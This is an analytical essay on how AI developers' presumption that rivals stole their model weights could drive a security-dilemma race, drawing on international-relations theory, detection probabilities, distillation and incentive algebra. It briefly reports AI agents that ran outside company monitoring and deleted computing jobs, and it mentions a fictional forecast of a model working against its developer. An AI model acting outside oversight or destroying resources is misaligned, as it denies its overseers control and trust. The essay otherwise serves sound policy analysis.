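# The security dilemma among AI developers who assume their models have been stolen

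## The security dilemma, the spiral model and stolen AI models

A security dilemma arises when steps one party takes to be safer make another less safe, so that both end up worse off. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain why states that want only to be left alone still arm against each other, and sometimes fight. It may also apply to the companies and governments that build advanced AI. A developer that assumes, without proof, that a rival has copied its best model may hurry to build a better one. The rival, which may assume the same about its own models, sees the hurry but not the reason for it, and has grounds to hurry too and to spy harder. The developer's assumption is *presumed theft*. When two rivals each assume this about the other, it is *mutual presumption*.

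### What a thief gets

To steal an AI model, a thief copies its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training is the computation that finds them, and for a leading model it occupies huge clusters of specialised chips for weeks or months. But a trillion weights at one or two bytes each take up only one or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anyone who copies the file, and knows or can work out how the numbers fit together, can run the model without training it.

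A thief who runs a stolen model privately avoids the owner's prices, usage rules and monitoring. The thief can also train the copy a little further, at a tiny fraction of the original cost, which may be enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The thief can also search the weights for weaknesses, some of which the owner's copies will share. An outsider with ordinary paid access can copy only some of the model's abilities, through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another and doesn't require access to the weights.

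The file does not include the training data and code, though, or the staff's knowledge, including which experiments failed. A few servers will run one copy, but running thousands of copies or training a successor takes data centres. If the owner has something better in six months, the thief must by then have learned enough to keep up, or must steal again. On the day of the theft, however, the owner's *lead*, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, shrinks to almost nothing, at least if the rival has the chips to use what it took.

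### Fear without hostile intent

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they have no natural point at which to stop gathering power. Herz was thinking of the atom bomb and a world divided into two blocs, but his argument also covered actors other than states, since he wrote of "men, or groups, or their leaders".

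The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. In a 1950 lecture, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians who come long afterwards often find two parties, each half in the right, in a "terrible predicament" that set them at cross-purposes. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he explains that you know you want nothing from the other side except guarantees of your own safety, but you can never properly keep in mind that the other side cannot see your intentions and so lacks the assurance you have. A developer that speeds up to win back a lead it thinks it has lost is in the same position.

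In his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, Butterfield argued that leaders could not overcome such mutual suspicion. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*. If Butterfield was right, promises between AI developers about their intentions will do little, and any remedy has to target something other than trust.

*Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) describes the dilemma as two decisions. Leaders first have to judge whether the other side's preparations are for self-protection or for changing the situation in its favour. They then have to choose whether to respond in kind or with reassurance. Booth and Wheeler argue that once leaders conclude that the other side is a definite threat, the dilemma is over and they face a plain strategic challenge. If that conclusion was a mistake, a confrontational response can create hostility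 that neither side intended and leave everybody less secure, an outcome Booth and Wheeler call a security paradox.

Presumed theft fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because a developer can plan on the basis that a competitor holds its weights and still have no view on whether the competitor means it harm. But it is easy to move from "they have our model" to "they are out to defeat us", and a developer that does so without noticing has judged its rival's intentions on very little evidence.

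### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out two rival accounts of how conflicts grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarize both.

In the *spiral model*, conflict grows out of punishment. One side threatens or penalises the other, expecting better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first side decides that the penalty was too mild and increases it, and this can continue until two parties with only minor differences are at war. In the *deterrence model*, conflict grows out of concessions. One side gives way, expecting goodwill, but the other infers that threats work and makes more of them. When the first side finally stands firm, the other may not believe it and may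 go too far.

Conciliation prevents war if the spiral model holds but causes it if the deterrence model holds, and the reverse is true of firmness. Domsalla, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, quotes Jervis's own summary that believers in deterrence worry about aggressors who underestimate the defenders' resolve, while spiral theorists expect each side to overestimate the other's hostility. Jervis (1988) notes in *War and Misperception* that overestimates and underestimates of hostility have each led to war, and that the appeasers of the 1930s completely misread Hitler.

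Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reports an exchange from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty that shows how a spiral can start among people who see themselves as harmless. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt itself a target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of guilt. A developer that thinks its own motives are obvious will make the same inference. It believes it is hurrying only because its model was stolen, so it concludes that a rival that takes alarm must have something to hide.

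The MIT notes give several tests for which account applies: whether the other side is an aggressor, whether it sees itself as one, whether its demands are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether the stakes are cumulative, so that what you concede today helps it take more tomorrow. The last test is the troublesome one for AI. If good models help to build better ones, a developer that chooses *pacing* (limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up) may give away an advantage that it cannot win back. That is a reason to be firm even with a rival that is only frightened. As Glaser (2024) puts it in *Fear Factor*, the usual prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but the solution for an insecure one is less simple.

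Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, doubts that a rival's conduct usually reveals its motive, because hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile acts. A rival might steal weights because it is afraid of falling behind or because it wants to dominate, so even proof of theft would not by itself tell the victim whether the spiral model applies.

Security competition can also produce a spiral when neither side misreads the other. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare separate such spirals from conflicts that feed on misperception, and reserve the term "spiral model" for the latter. Better information might stop a spiral driven by misperception but might do nothing for one driven by security competition alone. Jervis gives the example of two sides that each feel secure only with the larger army. They cannot both feel secure, even if both sincerely want mutual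 security. Two developers that each feel safe only with a lead would have the same problem.

### Attack, defence and a theft that removes nothing

Security dilemmas are worse in some conditions than in others, and Jervis named two variables that make the difference.

The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This divides into two questions. Does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack? And, with the forces each side already has, is it better to strike first than to wait? When defence is cheaper, each reaction in an arms race can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race settles down. When attack is cheaper and striking first gives an advantage, even peaceful states have to act early, on ambiguous evidence.

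The second variable is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor's arms purchases give others warning. Combining the two variables gives four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may find compatible ways to be safe |
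| Attack and defence look different | No security dilemma; aggression is possible, but gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the worst of these. Its leaders believed that attack had a large advantage. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured defenders, but their belief had already contributed to arms races and the rush to mobilise. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can be as dangerous as a real advantage.

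These terms come mostly from land warfare. Here, attack means stealing weights and defence means keeping them. The loss of territory is visible, and an army can sometimes win it back. When weights are copied, the owner's model keeps running as before, and a careful intruder or a disloyal employee may leave no trace in the logs. No counter-attack can reliably retrieve every copy, and the thief has to succeed only once. But the file is large, so an owner that strictly limits how much data can leave its machines can make copying slow and easier to notice. Whether attack or defence has the advantage for a particular developer is an empirical question, but the owner is badly placed to answer it because an undetected theft looks the same from inside the company as no theft at all.

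Weights do no better on the second variable, because defensive and offensive purposes are hard to tell apart. A model that can find flaws in its owner's software for the owner to repair can also find flaws in other people's software. A crash training programme looks the same from outside whatever its motive. Spying is also ambiguous, because an agent with enough access to check what a rival is building may have enough to copy it, and the rival cannot safely assume that the agent only checked.

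Computer security is a partial exception to the security dilemma. Jervis's clearest examples of purely defensive arms are fortifications, which cannot occupy anyone else's land. A well-guarded server likewise cannot take another developer's model. A developer that responds to presumed theft by improving its security therefore threatens its rival much less than one that responds by speeding up development. But better security may not fully reassure the rival. Booth and Wheeler report the strategists' objection that a shield can be a vital part of an attack when its owner also carries a sword, and a laboratory that outsiders cannot see into may be racing in secret.

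### Would either side rather race?

Whether two frightened developers can both hold back depends on what each wants most. Jervis explains this with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase the rabbit, and voicing those doubts makes the others more likely to do the same.

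This is an *assurance game*. Each developer prefers that both hold back over any other outcome, including getting ahead while the other holds back, but it will *race* (develop AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety work) if it expects the other to race. The payoffs determine how confident each must be in the other's restraint before it holds back.

The *prisoner's dilemma* differs from the assurance game in one preference. Each side would most like to race while the other holds back, so it has a reason to race even when it is sure of the other's restraint. In a single play, racing is the only rational choice. Jervis notes that repetition without a fixed end helps, because each side may then give up the ability to cheat if the other does too. Still, reassurance can be enough to prevent a race in an assurance game, while in a prisoner's dilemma it only lets the other side know that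 it can race unmatched.

Presumed theft makes restraint harder. It makes each side less confident that the other will cooperate, and it increases the harm to a side that holds back alone, which Jervis considers the strongest driver of the security dilemma. States with a margin of safety can wait to see what others do. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought that the United States had such a margin and could survive a Soviet lead, while the programme's advocates foresaw near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets built the bomb first. A developer with a year's lead also has time to wait, but if it presumes that its models have been stolen, it believes that it has lost that lead.

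Planners can also easily overlook joint restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

### The loop, link by link

Together these ideas suggest a loop with four links:

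1. Presumed theft leads a developer to build faster, to regain the lead that it thinks it has lost.
2. Faster development makes spying more valuable, since there is soon something better to steal.
3. More valuable espionage deepens suspicion, because each side knows what its models are worth to the other.
4. Deeper suspicion makes each side readier to presume theft the next time, and the loop begins again.

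Each link in the loop needs to be tested and could fail. A developer that presumes its models have been stolen might improve its security, or even slow down to avoid building more for a thief to take. Rapid progress might make a stolen model outdated before it is much use. The loop also depends on every link, so an argument for one link doesn't establish the whole loop.

The parties may be companies, states or both, and the links need not be equally strong in each case. Herz's argument assumes that there is no authority above the rivals. Two companies in the same country do have one, since they can sue over trade secrets and call the police. Two states have no such authority above them, and neither does a company that suspects a foreign intelligence service. That company usually has to rely on its own government for warning and protection, and the government may have its own reasons to want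 the company to go faster.

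## How a developer comes to presume that its models have been stolen

Most developers that presume their models have been stolen will have seen no sign of a theft. The presumption may still be reasonable, because someone can copy weights without leaving a sign. These developers have to rely on indirect evidence, mainly how good their defences are and how fast their rivals are improving.

### Why silence proves little

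Bayes' rule tells a developer how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. Let *p* be the probability that it assigned to theft before it looked at its alarms, and *d* the chance that a theft would have triggered one. Assume for simplicity that alarms never go off without a theft. Once the developer has heard nothing, the probability of theft is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If a developer has detected no theft, the probability that its weights have been stolen anyway is the chance of an undetected theft divided by the total chance of detecting nothing. That total includes both the case where nobody stole the weights and the case where someone did but the theft went undetected.

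Suppose 30 out of 100 developers have had their weights stolen. If security detects 20% of thefts, 6 of the 30 learn of the theft. Of the 94 developers that detect nothing, 24 have also lost their weights, so detecting nothing lowers a developer's estimated chance of having been robbed only from 30% to about 26%. If security detects 90% of thefts, only 3 of the 73 developers that detect nothing have lost their weights, and the estimate falls to about 4%.

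| Probability of theft before checking | After silence, if security catches 20% of thefts | After silence, if security catches 90% of thefts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 13% |

When detection is weak, clean logs barely change a developer's estimate of whether its models have been stolen, so two executives who disagreed before seeing the logs can still disagree about as much afterward. Detection systems also raise false alarms. If 5% of developers that have had no theft get one, an alarm from the weaker system raises the estimated probability of theft from 30% to only 63%.

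It is hard for a developer to estimate how likely it is to detect an intruder. It can hire testers to attack it and count how many it catches, but the testers may be less skilled than a state's best hackers. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher, describes how well a state can hide. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers whom Nevo links to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a back door into a widely used company's software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then picked more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had an estimated 14 months inside before anyone caught them. If a developer usually needs 14 months to find an intruder, having found none is almost no evidence that a model it finished six months ago hasn't been stolen.

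Two incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much the discovery of a breach can depend on luck. In April 2026 the company learned that contractors at outside vendors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including its powerful Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. It closed the route the same day, and nobody took any weights. The other incident appears in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's assessment of its own risks. An employee's AI agents, running outside the company's monitoring, deleted many computing jobs. The company found out because the jobs were missing, a sign that an intruder who only copied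 weights would not leave.

Nevo also gives a calculation about insiders that bears on how high the initial estimate should be. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees who can all read the weights, and is 98% confident in each that they would not leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The 98% is a guess about how each employee would respond to bribery or blackmail, not an observed rate, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 99.9%, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. Still, the calculation is a good argument for giving fewer people access.

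At 26%, theft is still less likely than not, but a developer can sensibly adopt it as a working assumption. Since no theft is about three times as likely as theft, planning for theft is worthwhile if ignoring a real one would do more than about three times as much harm as a needless precaution. Changing passwords and narrowing access should easily pass that test, but changing the whole pace of development might not. A developer that has got used to presuming theft when making security decisions may carry the assumption over to decisions about pace without redoing the calculation.

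### Can a developer keep its weights from a state?

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed the scale that most people in this debate use. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and many insiders.
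- Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 should stop the operations to which those states give top priority.

The leading companies are probably around level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with security reviews placed both companies at or just below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

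That objection carries limited weight because Anthropic has conceded the main point. When it introduced its current security standard with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it designed the measures to stop attackers without state backing. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August 2026 risk report, the company still excludes sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its protections. It adds that no developer of the most advanced models protects against such attackers. The report's public version lists ten security controls but blacks out caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell how effective each one is.

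Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a campaign to improve security that started in early April, after the company decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These measures should make theft harder and detection more likely, but Anthropic does not claim that they would stop a determined state.

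In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to protect weights from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. Between superpowers, they expect spying and sabotage to be fairly easy, and they use that expectation as the basis for a system of deterrence in which a rival would disrupt any state's bid for dominance through AI. On this view, even a developer that put more effort into security could not plausibly protect itself against a superpower, and it should plan accordingly.

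Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, replies that people confuse two goals, protecting research ideas and protecting model weights. He agrees that a company can't keep most of its research ideas secret for long. But weights are a very large file, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, since users and even most researchers only need to send the model requests and receive its answers. So a company could keep the weights in something like a vault that lets only certain kinds of traffic in and out, at a limited rate. A hypothetical two-terabyte file, for example, would take about twelve weeks to pass through a channel limited to one gigabyte an hour. Brundage points out that the organisations whose private keys underpin secure internet connections already protect those keys in routine use, although billions of people depend on them every day.

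The main weakness in his argument is that the vault doesn't exist yet. By his own account, the hardware features that would keep weights encrypted while the model runs did not work at the scale of real products when he wrote, and experts had not tested them enough. He also concedes that companies' current measures will not stop the best state attackers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what developers could build with enough money and government help, and how soon. A writer in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI improves over months. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Both could slow development, which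 gives a company in a close race a reason to delay them.

As of late 2026, even the optimists' view implies that a top state service would probably succeed if it made a serious attempt to steal a developer's models. But weak defences alone cannot justify a high estimate of the chance that the models have been stolen, because they don't show whether anyone has tried.

### No confirmed case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). In one of the nearest public cases, US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for taking AI trade secrets, rather than a finished model, and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

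The lack of a publicly confirmed case is good evidence against frequent, clumsy theft but poor evidence against one or two careful operations. As in the argument about alarms, the victim has to notice the theft, but here someone also has to announce it. Nevo observes in the interview that governments often keep the contents of a breach classified and that companies tend to play down the damage. If victims notice 20% of thefts and half of those become public, the public learns of one theft in ten.

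### What a rival's progress shows

A developer that can't learn much from its own logs may look for evidence of theft in its rivals' products instead. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model almost as good as the best American one. It may have done the research itself, distilled an American model, picked up leaked ideas, or used stolen weights. The release is evidence of theft only if it was more likely with a theft than without one. For illustration, if the chance of such a release is 60% after a theft and 50% without one, the release raises a 30% estimate of the probability of theft to 34%.

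The two chances are probably close, because a follower can make a good deal of progress cheaply even if it steals nothing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company with no more chips than last year can therefore reach last year's frontier for much less than the leader spent, if it learns or rediscovers the methods.

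Methods also leak more easily than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways for an outsider to get hold of one, and many need no hacking at all. A researcher can give away an important trick in a conversation or a conference talk, or take it to a new job. The experts they consulted thought approaches through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. A thief who has the weights can also work out some of the methods from them. So when a rival clearly knows a secret technique, the owner can't tell whether the rival stole a model or hired somebody who talked.

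### Distillation is not weight theft

The best-documented explanation is distillation. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and state that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

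The advisory seems careless in places. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The general charge does not depend on that list, since American companies had already reported similar campaigns. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

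The charge is distillation, which does not imply that anyone broke into a server and copied weights. The two are easy to confuse, partly because officials and journalists use the word "steal" for both. In April 2026, the White House circulated a memo about foreign companies that query American models through proxy accounts, and Axios ran the headline *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. An executive who remembers only the headline may think the government has confirmed a theft of weights.

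Heavy distillation is mild evidence that the companies doing it do not hold the weights. A company with its own copy of Claude could generate as much training data as its chips allowed, without paying for millions of requests or hiding behind proxies. MiniMax's quick switch to the new model suggests that it had no earlier access. But a Chinese intelligence service might hold the weights without sharing them with MiniMax, or a company might have the weights of one American model and distil another. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as companies get better at blocking distillation. A rival that distils today has at least shown that it wants the capabilities and will break rules to get them.

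Even the contribution of distillation is hard to measure. CNAS notes that a clean test would mean training a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that no outsider has what this requires. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, because science and programming skills are probably easier to extract, but so would a decision to spend scarce resources on commercially useful skills. If analysts cannot tell these two explanations apart, they have little hope of detecting stolen weights from benchmark scores.

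### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap vary with what the researchers measure. Most concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not available to train on. This suggests that public benchmarks make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

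A lag of several months is about what distillation and ordinary imitation would produce, since a follower can copy a model's answers only once it has access to the model. If Chinese companies were routinely building products on stolen weights, we would expect a smaller gap and no particular weakness on private tests. But a thief would be unwise to publish a stolen model, because the owner could download and recognise it. The thief would more likely use the copy in secret, perhaps for hacking or military research. The published gap is therefore a measure of how good the open models are, and little evidence of what a state may have in a closed data centre. It also leaves out the stronger models that leading American companies have not released, which may be the ones most worth stealing.

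### What each side thinks the other presumes

Mutual presumption requires both sides to suspect theft, but Chinese developers have less reason to suspect it than American ones. Nobody needs to steal a model that its developer has put on the internet, so a Chinese company that publishes its models can lose only its unreleased models, training data and methods. American companies are also ahead, so they would gain less from copying a Chinese model. A Chinese developer has more reason to fear that American agents are watching its work or preparing to disrupt it.

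Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang openly recommend that states use espionage and sabotage to deter dangerous AI projects. A Chinese official who reads this has grounds to suspect that such an operation is already under way.

Chinese authorities behave as if they expect American spying. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away confidential information. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security publicly accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time. Neither case involves a claim that Americans have stolen a Chinese model's weights, and there is little evidence that Chinese developers presume they have. But the general expectation of espionage could turn into a presumption of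 theft once Chinese developers have closed models worth taking.

Each side must also guess what the other presumes. This is easier for China, because American companies publish their security weaknesses. Anyone who reads that no frontier developer can stop a top state attacker will realise that those developers cannot rule out a theft, and that some are probably preparing for one.

An innocent rival may still underestimate how strong the suspicion is. It knows it has taken nothing, so it may expect the owner to relax as months pass without an alarm. But in the example with weak detection, the absence of an alarm only lowered the owner's estimate of the probability of theft from 30% to 26%. The rival then sees the owner tighten its security and perhaps change its pace of development. Since the rival has stolen nothing, it looks for another explanation, and hostility is the obvious one. This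 is Butterfield's predicament again, except that the rival's innocence is a plain fact. The rival has no good way to demonstrate it, because a thief would also deny the theft. A Chinese company that sincerely denies it may not know what its own government's hackers have taken, and an American company is in much the same position with the NSA.

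## Whether presumed theft makes a developer speed up or slow down

Opinions differ on whether a developer that plans as if a rival has its best model will develop the next one faster or slower. Some expect it to speed up, because the theft has used up the time it meant to spend on safety. Others expect it to slow down, because there is little point in taking risks to build something the rival will copy anyway. If the second group is right, presumed theft does not set off the security dilemma.

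### A lead is time for caution

A developer that is 12 months ahead can spend nine months testing a new model and still be in front. If a theft cuts its lead to 2 months, the same nine months of testing would leave it seven months behind. The model's risks haven't changed, but the developer now has to finish testing in under two months if it wants to stay ahead.

tlevin, a user of LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives a version of this argument with numbers. Developer X has a model that can do 90% of the work of AI research. With its present chips X could reach *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in two steps of four months each. Developer Y gets hold of the weights but has only a fifth of the chips, so each step would take it 20 months. Without the weights, Y would need about 18 months, and at least 12, just to build a similar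 model of its own.

On these best guesses, X needs 8 months and Y needs 40, so X could take 32 extra months and still finish first. But nobody knows how long such steps take, and tlevin's argument depends on that uncertainty. X thinks Y might need as little as 5 months. Y knows even less about X, and thinks X might need as little as one month. Both are very afraid of coming second, so they plan for the bad case. If Y had never got the weights, X could have counted on 17 months instead of 5. It could have put more than half of its chips into safety work and used the time to negotiate.

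tlevin applies the ranges for one step to two steps, which seems to be a mistake. The totals should probably be about twice as long, which would give X at least 10 months after a theft and 22 without one. X would still have an extra year without a theft, and 10 months is still uncomfortably close to the 8 that X needs at full speed. So the argument holds, but only for a developer that plans around its worst plausible guess, because one that planned around its best guess would have time to spare even after the theft.

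Another commenter in tlevin's thread describes a slightly different scenario, in which a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster but guards it badly, and China steals it at once. The US government then secures the company so thieves can't reach its later models, but Chinese research has already sped up a great deal, and the United States races towards AI much smarter than humans to stay ahead. The commenter argues that if the company had prepared extreme security earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and would probably have delayed the most dangerous systems for longer.

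*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a similar pattern. China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model belonging to the leading American company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain responds by closing many of the fast internet connections to its data centres. The file for its next model, Agent-3, is about ten terabytes, so a similar theft would now take more than three months, and China steals neither Agent-3 nor its successor. When OpenBrain's staff later find signs that the successor is working against them, China is only months behind, which is a powerful reason to press on. The theft has made slowing down riskier, but the company still does so in one of the forecast's two endings.

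These stories are all hypothetical and come from people who share many assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence. They do show how the mechanism could work, though all of them involve a model that speeds up AI research itself.

For other models the lost lead may be small. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if openly published models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, a thief gains little by taking the best. But a country that was behind could leap ahead by stealing an unreleased model that made its owner's research five times faster. The best open-weight models trail by about four months, so a developer that presumes a model it already sells has been stolen has lost roughly that much of its lead over anyone who could have used an open model instead. It has lost far more if it presumes that the model its own researchers work with has been stolen.

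### A prize that the loser will copy

If a state builds a decisive AI system and its rival steals a copy within weeks, winning the race is worth less than it seemed and losing is less bad, because the winner is only briefly the sole holder of the system. Both effects weaken the case for rushing. A developer that secures its weights better reduces these effects and so strengthens the case for rushing.

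A little algebra makes this more exact. Let *W* be the value to a developer of winning and keeping the prize to itself, and *L* the value of losing to a rival that keeps it. Let *q* be the chance that the loser copies the winner's model immediately. If that happens, both sides have the model and it no longer matters who built it. Call the value of this shared outcome *S*. Winning is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* + *qS* on average, and losing is worth (1 − *q*)*L* + *qS*. The incentive to win is the difference:

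(1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*)

With *W* = 100 and *L* = 0, the incentive is 100 if copying is impossible and 20 if the chance of copying is 0.8. A developer that would accept considerable danger to gain 100 should accept much less danger to gain 20.

*S* drops out only because the loser copies the winner whichever side wins. Suppose that the rival can steal from the developer but not vice versa, and that sharing is worth 50. At *q* = 0.8, winning is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 to the developer, while losing is still worth 0. Its incentive therefore falls to 60, rather than to 20 as it does when both sides can steal. This may be the more realistic case for an American company that fears Chinese spies, since it probably doesn't expect the NSA to give it a stolen Chinese model.

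The copying also has to be quick and complete. If the thief needs six months to find enough chips and get the model working well, the winner is the only one able to use it well during that time. When models speed up research, those six months could provide most of the benefit of winning.

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan makes the same argument by comparing two extremes. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage by training one, and AGI would arrive only if some rich group paid for it as charity. If nobody could steal a model, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the pressure to race would be enormous. Jordan concludes that each improvement in security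 makes racing a bit more attractive. He sets aside the danger that thieves would misuse stolen models, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that.

On LessWrong, habryka, one of the site's developers, raised a similar doubt in reply to tlevin. He argued that an AI developer will feel much less tempted to sprint if it thinks its opponents can catch up almost immediately. He was not confident about this, and said he didn't know whether protecting models from theft makes races better or worse overall.

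Rivals can also catch up without stealing, which reduces the incentive to win in the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri argues that if leads disappear within months, a government that scraps safety rules to get ahead gives up permanent protections for a temporary lead. This is a good reason for governments to slow down, but a poor basis for predicting that they will. Abiri wrote the article because so many policymakers had drawn the opposite conclusion when leads were already short.

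The other factor in the formula, *W* − *L*, may be smaller than racers think. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. If the winner can't control what it has built, winning may be no better than losing, and then there is no reason to race at any level of security. But a developer acts on its own estimates of *W* and *L*, and those who are racing presumably believe the difference is large.

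### Why investors pay for models that a spy could take

Jordan noticed that his argument led to a false prediction. Security was so weak that several governments would steal AGI at once, so nobody should have been willing to invest heavily in it. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with AGI as its explicit goal. He asked his readers why, and said he found investment in open-source models just as mysterious.

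Most thieves probably do not compete for the company's customers. An intelligence service that copies a model for its own use takes no sales from the owner. A foreign company that tried to sell the copy might face lawsuits in the countries with the most profitable customers, and its model would soon be outdated. Even companies that publish their weights can earn money by running the models for customers who don't want to do it themselves.

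If that is right, investors and governments should put different numbers into the formula. For an investor, *W* and *L* are mostly money, and *q* is the chance that a competitor copies the model and sells it successfully. For a government, *W* and *L* are mostly security, and *q* is the chance that a rival state gets the model at all. The same espionage could cut a government's incentive by four-fifths and barely change an investor's. The commenter in tlevin's thread assumes something like this, since the company in that story builds its model for commercial reasons and the risk of theft does little to deter it.

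Investors may also have given theft very little thought, or expected security to improve before AGI arrived. We can't tell from the $40 billion which of these explanations is right, but under any of them, a high risk of theft did not prevent the investment. This counts against the idea that presumed theft will slow companies down much.

### One past theft or every future one?

The two arguments usually concern different thefts, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the stories about speeding up, a rival has already copied one model but the developer expects to protect the next one, whereas in the arguments for slowing down, a rival will copy the next one too.

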